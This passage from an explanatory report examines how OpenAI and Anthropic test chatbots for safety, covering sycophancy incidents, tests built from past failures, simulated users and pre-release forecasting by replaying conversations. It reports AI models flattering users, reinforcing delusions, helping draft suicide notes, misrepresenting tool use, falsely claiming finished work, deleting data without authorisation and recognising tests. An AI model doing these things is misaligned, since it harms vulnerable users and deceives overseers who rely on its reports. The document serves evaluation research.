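OpenAI has done better at keeping its promise to announce small updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for updates to existing models, including two from October 2026. The evidence on blocking releases is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from use inside the company, followed by a period of restricted internal use. OpenAI introduced these measures because the model can act autonomously and find security flaws, so they do not show that excessive flattery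 would stop a release. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether OpenAI now gives testers' doubts more weight, because system cards mostly report scores.

The commercial pressure continued. After GPT-5 came out, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal rewards much the same behaviour that had made HH look successful.

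### Whether live monitoring worked

The response to HH was successful in one respect, its speed. OpenAI recognised the problem about two days after completing the release and had a partial fix in place that night. Speed mattered because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

But the public may have been mostly responsible for finding the fault. OpenAI did not routinely measure sycophancy, and the ratings and return visits it did measure had favoured HH in the trial. OpenAI writes that staff spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but it published none of those figures. The public complaints were probably decisive if ratings stayed high after the full release, but if ratings fell sharply, OpenAI could have caught the fault through its own monitoring.

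GG is a harder test because its flattery was milder. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders began getting strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were at the time searching for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI kept GG in use until HH replaced it, and later brought GG back.

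The case that monitoring failed is therefore stronger. It led to quick action when a fault annoyed outspoken users, but did much less about flattery that people enjoyed. OpenAI could have looked for such flattery without waiting for complaints by scoring a random sample of replies for sycophancy, as it did four months later for GPT-5. If it had compared GG with the previous version in this way, it might have discovered in March that the flattery was increasing.

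## Tests built from past failures

OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, then began testing new models for flattery to catch the fault if it returned. Companies also build tests from individual conversations that went wrong and run them on each new model. The scores are easy to misread because the conversations are unusually hard, and companies often choose them because an older model failed on them.

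### Turning a conversation into a test

To make a test from the conversation about the tablets, staff first remove whatever could identify the man, such as his doctor's name and his employer. They have to be careful, because software that deleted every number would also delete the doses, and the conversation is harmless without them.

Next they cut the conversation just after the message that calls for a good reply and discard the old model's reply. Cutting it at the thirtieth message tests whether a new model detects that the dose has quadrupled, while cutting it earlier, where he says he took two tablets on Tuesday, tests whether the model detects the first increase.

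The standard for this case comes from the taxonomy's entry on rising doses, which clinicians wrote. Engineers give the new model the shortened conversation and have it write the next reply perhaps 20 times, because its output varies. A grader then checks each reply against the standard. If 17 of the 20 meet it, the model scores 85% on this case. Every later model has to take the same test.

The test keeps everything before the cut unchanged, including a dozen or so replies in which the old model ignored the rising dose. A better model might have warned the user at the second tablet, and the conversation would then have gone differently. The test therefore measures whether a model can correct the course of a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether the model would have let it go wrong.

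### Keeping test cases out of training

The company will also want to train the model on its failures. If the same conversation is used for training and testing, the model may learn only the right answer to that conversation. Writing 50 variations and using 40 for training and 10 for testing doesn't solve this, because the model has already been trained on something very close to each test case. It is safer to train and test on different kinds of case, for example by training on sleeping tablets and testing on painkillers. A good score then suggests that the model has learned to detect rising doses in general.

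Repeated use can also make a test less reliable, even if the company never trains on it. If engineers compare 30 candidate versions and choose the one with the best score, that score is probably partly due to luck. They can get a more accurate score by testing the chosen version on a second set of cases that they use only after making their choice.

OpenAI separated some of its cases in this way when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The tests used jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Other models wrote these prompts, and half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra refused 98.3% of attempts in the severe violence category. Even if all its failures were in the held-out half, it refused about 97% of those prompts, so it had learned more than the tricks in its training data.

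### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI built Production Benchmarks, its main collection of hard cases, around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. It groups them by subject, such as self-harm, hate and sexual content, and in October 2025 it added sets for mental health and emotional reliance. It tests the model without the detectors and other safeguards that protect users of the released chatbot.

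The main score, at first called not_unsafe, is the share of replies that a language model judges to contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. This is a low standard, since a curt refusal would meet it, and so might the polite answer about when to take the tablets, unless a policy covers rising doses.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI renamed the score "safe completion rate". The score now also covers the model's actions, such as those in a connected service. A reply still only has to avoid breaking the rules to pass, so OpenAI also measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on both measures. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI cautions that some high scores against jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

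Some of the test sets seem to be small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does not give the number of conversations, but all seven scores for gore are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the gore set has 65 conversations. If so, GPT-5.5 passed 52 of them (0.800), and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, passed 46 (0.708). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna passed only 38, which is harder to explain by chance.

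Scores from different system cards are even harder to compare. OpenAI's card for the October 2025 update gives the August version of GPT-5 a score of 0.507 on a new test set for emotional reliance. The GPT-5.1 card gives the same version 0.688, probably because the test or the grader had changed. OpenAI warns readers about such changes and reruns several older models for each new table, so comparisons within a table are safer.

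### Errors that users reported

In a separate test for factual errors, OpenAI uses conversations in which users flagged a mistake by an earlier model, with identifying details removed. A new model answers again, and OpenAI checks whether the reply contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user reported.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose a chatbot overstated the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and the user reported it. A new model might give the right dose but wrongly add that the drug is safe to take with alcohol. It would fail the check for any error but pass the check for the reported error, even though the new mistake could be just as dangerous.

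GPT-5.6 Sol repeated reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. Someone who saw only the first result would overestimate the improvement. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones.

The test can contain only errors that somebody noticed, so a model could become better at avoiding obvious mistakes while still making plausible ones.

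### Continuing old conversations with Claude

Anthropic tests whether newer versions of Claude can recover from the mistakes of older ones. It takes real conversations that users shared through the feedback button, without their names, and has a newer model continue them from the middle, a technique called prefilling. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes changing direction harder.

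Anthropic used this method and two others to test replies about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation over several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuation of a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 looked almost as safe as its successors on single messages. But when it had to continue a troubled conversation, it responded appropriately only about a third of the time. The continuation test is harder than ordinary use, so its results don't mean that Opus 4.1 mishandled two-thirds of conversations about self-harm.

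The results for sycophancy were much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected its course in 10% of the continued conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, in 37%. These percentages may understate how well the models did, because for this test Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those with bad replies. If half of them contained no sycophancy to correct, even a perfect model might have scored only 50%. Anthropic does not report how many needed correcting, though it accepts that all three models have considerable room to improve.

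Anthropic attributes the differences between the models to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Twenty messages into a friendly conversation about a business plan, a warm model may be less likely to tell the user that the plan was weak from the start.

This is plausible, but the models differ in more than their willingness to disagree. Anthropic could test the explanation by training two versions of Opus that differ only in how much they push back. It would then need to measure how often each version corrects its course and how users with sound plans react to it.

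Opus 4.5 did well when a conversation started from scratch. Anthropic had another model play a user over dozens of exchanges and a third model judge the result. All three 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Opus 4.5 may therefore be good at avoiding flattery but bad at stopping once it has begun. That would matter most to people who stay in one long conversation, as many users with delusions might.

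### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person according to a written description, which might cover the person's situation, beliefs and writing style. Because the simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, a good early reply can change the rest of the conversation, which isn't possible with a fixed transcript.

OpenAI runs such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users meant to be realistic but also to provoke failures. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card, its earlier tests with several messages were typically very long conversations that already contained bad replies from past models. The grader judges only the final reply in a fixed conversation but every reply in one with a simulated user, where the score is the share of replies that break no rule. The table gives scores from the GPT-5.6 card, and its first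 column of scores comes from the fixed conversations in Production Benchmarks.

| Model | Self-harm, fixed conversations | Self-harm, simulated users | Mental health, simulated users | Emotional reliance, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.753 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.917 | 0.868 | 0.820 | 0.915 |
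| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.991 | 0.953 |

In tests with simulated users, the self-harm score rose until GPT-5.4 and then fell, with the share of replies that broke the rules increasing about sixfold, from 2.3% to 14.4%. The card does not explain the fall. The more capable models were not always safer, since the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.947. OpenAI later reported that 9.9% of replies broke the rules for the version of GPT-5.6 Sol it put into ChatGPT in August, though the two figures may not be comparable.

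The fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is probably real. Even if OpenAI had graded only 100 independent replies from each model, chance would rarely produce a gap of 11 points. The further fall to GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance, even with 1,000 replies from each model. Replies from the same conversation tend to be similar, which makes the scores less certain than these sample sizes suggest.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on the fixed self-harm conversations but no better with simulated users. A company that ran only the fixed test would have concluded that the newer model was safer.

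Scoring replies individually can also make long conversations look safer than they are. If 85.6% of replies are acceptable and failures occur independently, only about 21% of ten-reply conversations will contain no failures. But failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the actual share would be higher.

GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulated tests. According to OpenAI, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their GPT-5.6 counterparts. If the test did not change much, GPT-6 Sol probably still did worse on self-harm than GPT-5.4.

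OpenAI also gave Astra conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is typically not clear from any single message. Such conversations are much closer to the case of the man with the tablets than a test with an open request for harmful advice is. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on these conversations too, both on its own and when it received safety signals from other conversations.

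Simulated users are useful only if they resemble real ones. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. In August 2026, it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model variants, including some from both companies. More than 30 clinical experts helped Transluce define the 14 kinds of behaviour that it used automatic judges to detect.

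The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, the range was 69–82%. Transluce tested the older models through the developer interface, so they may have behaved differently than in the companies' own apps. Still, the high figures show how much results depend on a test's difficulty. Anthropic had previously considered Opus 4.1, Opus 4's direct successor, to have very low rates of sycophancy.

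Transluce also found a problem that an older test might have missed. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing even when details suggested the story was about the user's own suicide. In a few cases, they helped write farewell notes to relatives. The models seemed to treat these requests as practical tasks. A company could turn such conversations into permanent tests.

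A model may behave better with a simulated user if it recognises the simulation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), in which GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion may be too strong for conversations about mental health, because the results he discusses come largely from agent tasks. A company could check whether its simulations are recognisable by asking the model, or people, to tell simulated conversations from real ones.

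### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when nearly every model scores so close to the maximum that it no longer shows which is safer. Anthropic's single-message test is nearly saturated, with Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 only 1.4 percentage points apart. On a 300-case test, a model that fails 1% of the time will fail about three cases and one that fails half as often will fail one or two, so chance can easily make the safer model score worse.

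OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks because its older "Standard" evaluations had become relatively saturated. It has used simulated users to make further progress where other tests became similarly saturated. With GPT-6 Astra, it dropped two tests of whether hidden instructions in outside material can mislead a model, because recent models had saturated them.

Scores usually fall when a company introduces a harder test, even if its models have not changed. Running the old models on the new test, as OpenAI does, prevents readers from mistaking the lower scores for a decline in the models. The company should also run the old test occasionally, since a fault can return. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's extremism test, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.925. OpenAI might have missed this drop if it had retired the test after three perfect results.

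New tests can also cover subjects that the old ones left out. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, includes this test alongside the simulated users and the errors users flagged. Outsiders can run a public test, but its conversations may accidentally enter the training data of later models, which would make the test easier for them.

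### Why old failures flatter a new model

A test made from one model's failures favours any other model, including one that is no safer. Suppose an old version of a chatbot replies once to each of 1,000 difficult conversations, and each reply has a 10% chance of being bad. The company makes a test from the 100 or so conversations that got bad replies. The new version also has a 10% chance of giving a bad reply to each, so it passes about 90. The company appears to have fixed 90% of the failures, although the new version is no safer than the old one.

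This is regression to the mean. When people choose cases because of an extreme result that was partly due to luck, the next result is usually closer to the average. The old version would also pass about 90 of the 100 if it answered again, so the company can remove this error by testing both versions again.

Fresh answers remove only part of the bias, because models also have lasting weaknesses. In the next example, each version always fails on certain conversations and always succeeds on the others.

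| Conversations | Number | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 20 | Fails | Fails |
| Hard only for the old version | 30 | Fails | Passes |
| Hard only for the new version | 30 | Passes | Fails |
| Easy for both | 920 | Passes | Passes |

Suppose the old and new versions of a chatbot are tested on the same 1,000 conversations, and each fails 50, or 5%. If the company instead builds its test from the old version's 50 failures, the old version scores 0% and the new one 60%. Repeating the test would give the same result, because it leaves out the 30 conversations that only the new version gets wrong.

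OpenAI's jailbreak results probably contain some of this bias. On the prompts about severe violence, GPT-5.5 refused 38.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48.3% and GPT-6 Astra 98.3%. OpenAI notes that low scores for the older models are expected, because the attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra also did better against attackers that adapted to each model's answers. This is stronger evidence that Astra is harder to trick, because such attackers look for the new model's own weaknesses.

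The choice of conversations may also have exaggerated Anthropic's progress on self-harm. The conversations that the models had to continue came from older Claude models, and Anthropic's description implies that it selected ones with inappropriate replies. If Opus 4.1 wrote some of those replies, the test was biased against it. Opus 4.5 led Opus 4.1 by 55 percentage points on this test and by 30 on the other test of conversations with several messages, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

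A company can reduce the bias by collecting failures from several models and adding those of each new model as reviewers find them. Each addition changes the set, so the company has to retest every model. A model whose failures were just added will also score worse, even if its behavior hasn't changed. OpenAI does not report which models supplied the cases for Production Benchmarks, so readers can't tell how much of the changes in its scores comes from the choice of cases.

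## Forecasting failure rates by replaying ordinary conversations

Scores on hard cases don't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates this before a release with deployment simulation, in which the new model answers a random sample of conversations that people recently had with the old one. Most of these conversations are harmless. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the released chatbot will fail.

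### The five steps

Williams and colleagues first draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic. They then cut each conversation off after the sampled message, as in the tests built from past failures.

Second, the unreleased model writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to the real product's. Third, an automatic audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the company's list. Fourth, the team adds these to the list, finalises the grader's instructions for every category and counts the failures. If the grader marks 12 replies in 100,000 as encouraging emotional dependence, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.

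In the fifth step, after the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the audit missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were. Because the graders stay the same, a change in grading can't make a forecast look better or worse than it was.

### How well the forecasts predicted changes

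The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as replies that assist self-harm or reinforce delusions. Most of the other nine concern deceiving the user, for example by falsely claiming to have finished a task.

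The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's tests on challenging prompts in nine categories for each of three releases, making 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the tests did so in 7.

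Part of this gap comes from the extremism test, which could not predict any change because every model had a perfect score. It accounted for three of the tests' six misses. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the tests in 7 of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. Still, a company relying on the extremism test would have had no warning that extremist replies would rise from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

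These figures start from the changes that happened, but before a release a company sees only the predicted changes and needs to know how many will come true. In the same 27 comparisons, the replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases. In seven of those 12, a change that large followed in the predicted direction.

Among the other five, the forecast for self-harm was the least accurate. The replay predicted that harmful replies would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2, but the real rate fell from 5.5 to 5.0. A company that trusted the forecast would have thought it had prevented about four-fifths of these replies. A rate of 1.3 is only one to three replies in a replay of 100,000 or 200,000 conversations, so it can vary a lot by chance.

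### Measuring the size of an error

To measure how far a forecast was off, the researchers divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

multiplicative error = larger rate ÷ smaller rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 1.5 if the real rate is 15. A ratio suits rare failures because a gap of 5 per 100,000 is trivial when the real rate is 300 but serious when it is 1. The researchers add half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The median error across all the forecasts was 1.5.

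The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The arithmetic may be right, but this misleads the user about where the answer came from. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The next table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that GPT-5.4 will have the same rates as GPT-5.2. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

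| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
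| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The results did not support the researchers' main hypothesis, that the replay would forecast failure rates better than assuming no change. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that occurred. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the replay would occur about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

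Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The replay predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This partly follows from how they divided the categories, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. Nobody knows before a release which group a category will fall into.

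Assuming no change would also have been more accurate than the replay forecast for self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence. The differences are small for the first two, but for emotional dependence the forecast did not predict any increase, and the rate rose about two and a half times. The replay was most useful for false statements about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple.

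A second hypothesis, that the replay would forecast failure rates better than the challenging-prompt tests, had more support. To turn test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The replay scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), though a line through three points is not a strong baseline. The researchers corrected a mistake in the test-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation. The correction made their own method look worse, and they published the results from before and after it.

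### Searching for failures nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a replay of that release and detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before users encountered it. OpenAI knows of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic during the period, so the audit has had only one test of this kind, on a fairly common failure.

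An audit of the real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, and very rarely fewer than ten. If this assumption is right, GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have a new behaviour at that rate or above. But one detected behaviour is little evidence that the audit detects everything that appears ten times, and the researchers searched for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, rather than for new kinds of harmful advice.

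### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a second replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4. Any difference between this replay's failure rate and the real failure rate must come from the replay environment or chance. Both replays use the same model and environment, so any difference between them comes from the conversations.

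Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000, the second replay gives 12 and the real rate is 30. The changed conversations account for a factor of 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, which multiply to the full error of 3. The two errors can also cancel out. If the second replay gave 20 and the real rate were 10, the forecast would look perfect even though each source had caused an error of a factor of 2, in opposite directions.

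The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. If they are right, forecasts should improve, but confirming this requires another comparison with real outcomes.

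Tools are harder to reproduce. A web search may return different results a month later, and it isn't safe to let an unreleased model edit files or send messages on live systems. In a trial with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, another model therefore simulated the tools. With only the basic setup, a judge model that compared a replay with the original mistook the replay for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to outside services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

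Changes in conversations caused smaller errors but complicate any comparison over time. Failure rates typically varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. New system prompts and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

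### Can models tell that it is a test?

Williams and colleagues checked whether replay makes a test harder to recognise by giving complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of standard tests. The standard tests were recognisable from their exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

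The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for unprompted mentions that someone might be testing its alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but 26.8% of the time in tests designed to provoke scheming against the model's developers.

Replay clearly looks more natural than these standard tests, which consisted of programming tasks, mathematics and other questions, and scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or deceive. But the tests did not include conversations about mental health with a simulated user, or hard cases taken from real traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its tests already use real conversations and avoid the problem, so replay may not look much more natural than those.

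The advantage may also shrink as models more often suspect that they are being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference remained when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had shown awareness of a test. This suggests that test awareness didn't cause the difference, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

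### The forecasts for GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol before its wide release. OpenAI had both GPT-5.6 Sol and the previous model, GPT-5.5, answer a sample of GPT-5.5's ChatGPT conversations, and compared the two replays. Any distortion that affects both models equally cancels out in the comparison.

OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Four categories showed changes that it considered statistically significant:

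| Failure | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | Up 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies |
| Bad replies about mental health | Down about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Down 10% |
| Misrepresenting whether work was complete | Down about 30% |

OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of tests. At that level, a test has up to a 10% chance of showing a change in a rate that has not changed. Across the study's 20 categories, about two of the reported changes could therefore be false alarms. The usual correction would divide 0.1 by 20 and require a p-value below 0.005.

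The mental health forecast is more credible because results also improved in tests with simulated users. In those tests, the share of bad replies fell about twentyfold, from 18% to 0.9%, but the replay predicted a fall of less than half in ordinary use. A company that advertised the twentyfold drop would exaggerate the improvement most users could expect to notice.

OpenAI also measured the replay environment's error by comparing GPT-5.5's replayed replies with its real ones. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception, and chance could not explain several of the errors for misaligned behaviour. A predicted 10% fall in concealed uncertainty is much smaller than an error of 1.5, so it is informative only if the replay distorts both models in nearly the same way.

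OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not carry out the study's fifth step, checking them, for that model. It acknowledged that it had since changed the replay too much to check them fairly, and promised to prioritize making such checks possible in future system cards. The changes also make it hard to compare rates over time. The forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, about a seventh of the rate the study had measured for GPT-5.4, but at least part of that drop may come from the new method.

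The system cards of the next two months did not provide the check. OpenAI's August card for an updated GPT-5.6 Sol has no replay results, although a replay could have helped explain why the offline tests showed worse replies about self-harm and the live experiments did not. The forecasting section of the September card covered coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff and did not report how the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol had turned out.

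OpenAI has made a limited check of its forecasts for coding. It predicted from the July replay that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that users had not authorised, such as deleting data. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company. However, some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI was not forecasting from the older model's traffic alone.

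### What a replay leaves out

The new model writes only one reply, which is all the grader judges. Like a fixed test conversation, a replay can't show whether the conversation would have gone wrong if the new model had handled it from the start, or how the user would have reacted to a better reply. The researchers found in early experiments that regenerating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That may hold for most categories but not for emotional dependence, which can develop over weeks.

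The sample also excludes Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Someone who wants to discuss suicidal thoughts without leaving a record might well choose a Temporary Chat, and someone worried about a diagnosis might upload a medical letter. The forecasts could be wrong for these people even if they are accurate for the remaining conversations.

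Grader errors are harder to detect because the same graders produce both the forecast and the result used to check it. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5 in every 100,000 harmless replies, about the rate the study reports for self-harm. Even if no reply had assisted self-harm, the forecast and the measured rate would both be about 5 per 100,000, and the forecast would look accurate. If the grader missed rising doses, both figures would leave them out. A successful forecast therefore shows that OpenAI can predict how its graders will label replies, but people still have to check those labels.

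For deception, the graders also read the model's private reasoning. They might miss a model that learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of it.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Pinterest does when it estimates prevalence. This would still miss failures that depend on a new feature, because nobody could have used that feature in the old conversations.

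### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT, and users agreed to let them publish the chats without identifying details.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The failure rates they predicted from these were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference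 could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat conversations as it had with real users, even though those conversations took place long before the model existed. But 95% of the estimates were accurate only to within a factor of about 11, so an estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. The errors were far larger in six categories related to tools and longer tasks, including false claims about finished work.

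WildChat is also poorly suited to studying conversation-level failures. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few were long enough to show a delusion or dependence developing.

Replaying conversations is mainly useful to outsiders for comparing companies, which can't share their private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag replies it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

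The agreement is striking because the methods use such different conversations. It may mean that WildChat reveals tendencies that also matter in dangerous situations, or that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. Sheahan and Carroll do not choose between these explanations. They also acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

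An outsider could use this method to test whether one company's model gives noticeably more bad answers than another's to short, everyday questions. The results would be much less reliable as an estimate of how often a model fails real users, especially for models not made by OpenAI, because the researchers could compare WildChat only with OpenAI's real traffic.

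## Evidence from outside the company

People outside a company rarely see users' private conversations with its chatbot, but some obtain them after something goes wrong. Relatives may find the chats on a phone, and lawyers can ask a court for the company's records. Researchers can also test a chatbot directly. Several laws now require companies to report certain problems to officials.

### Raine v. OpenAI

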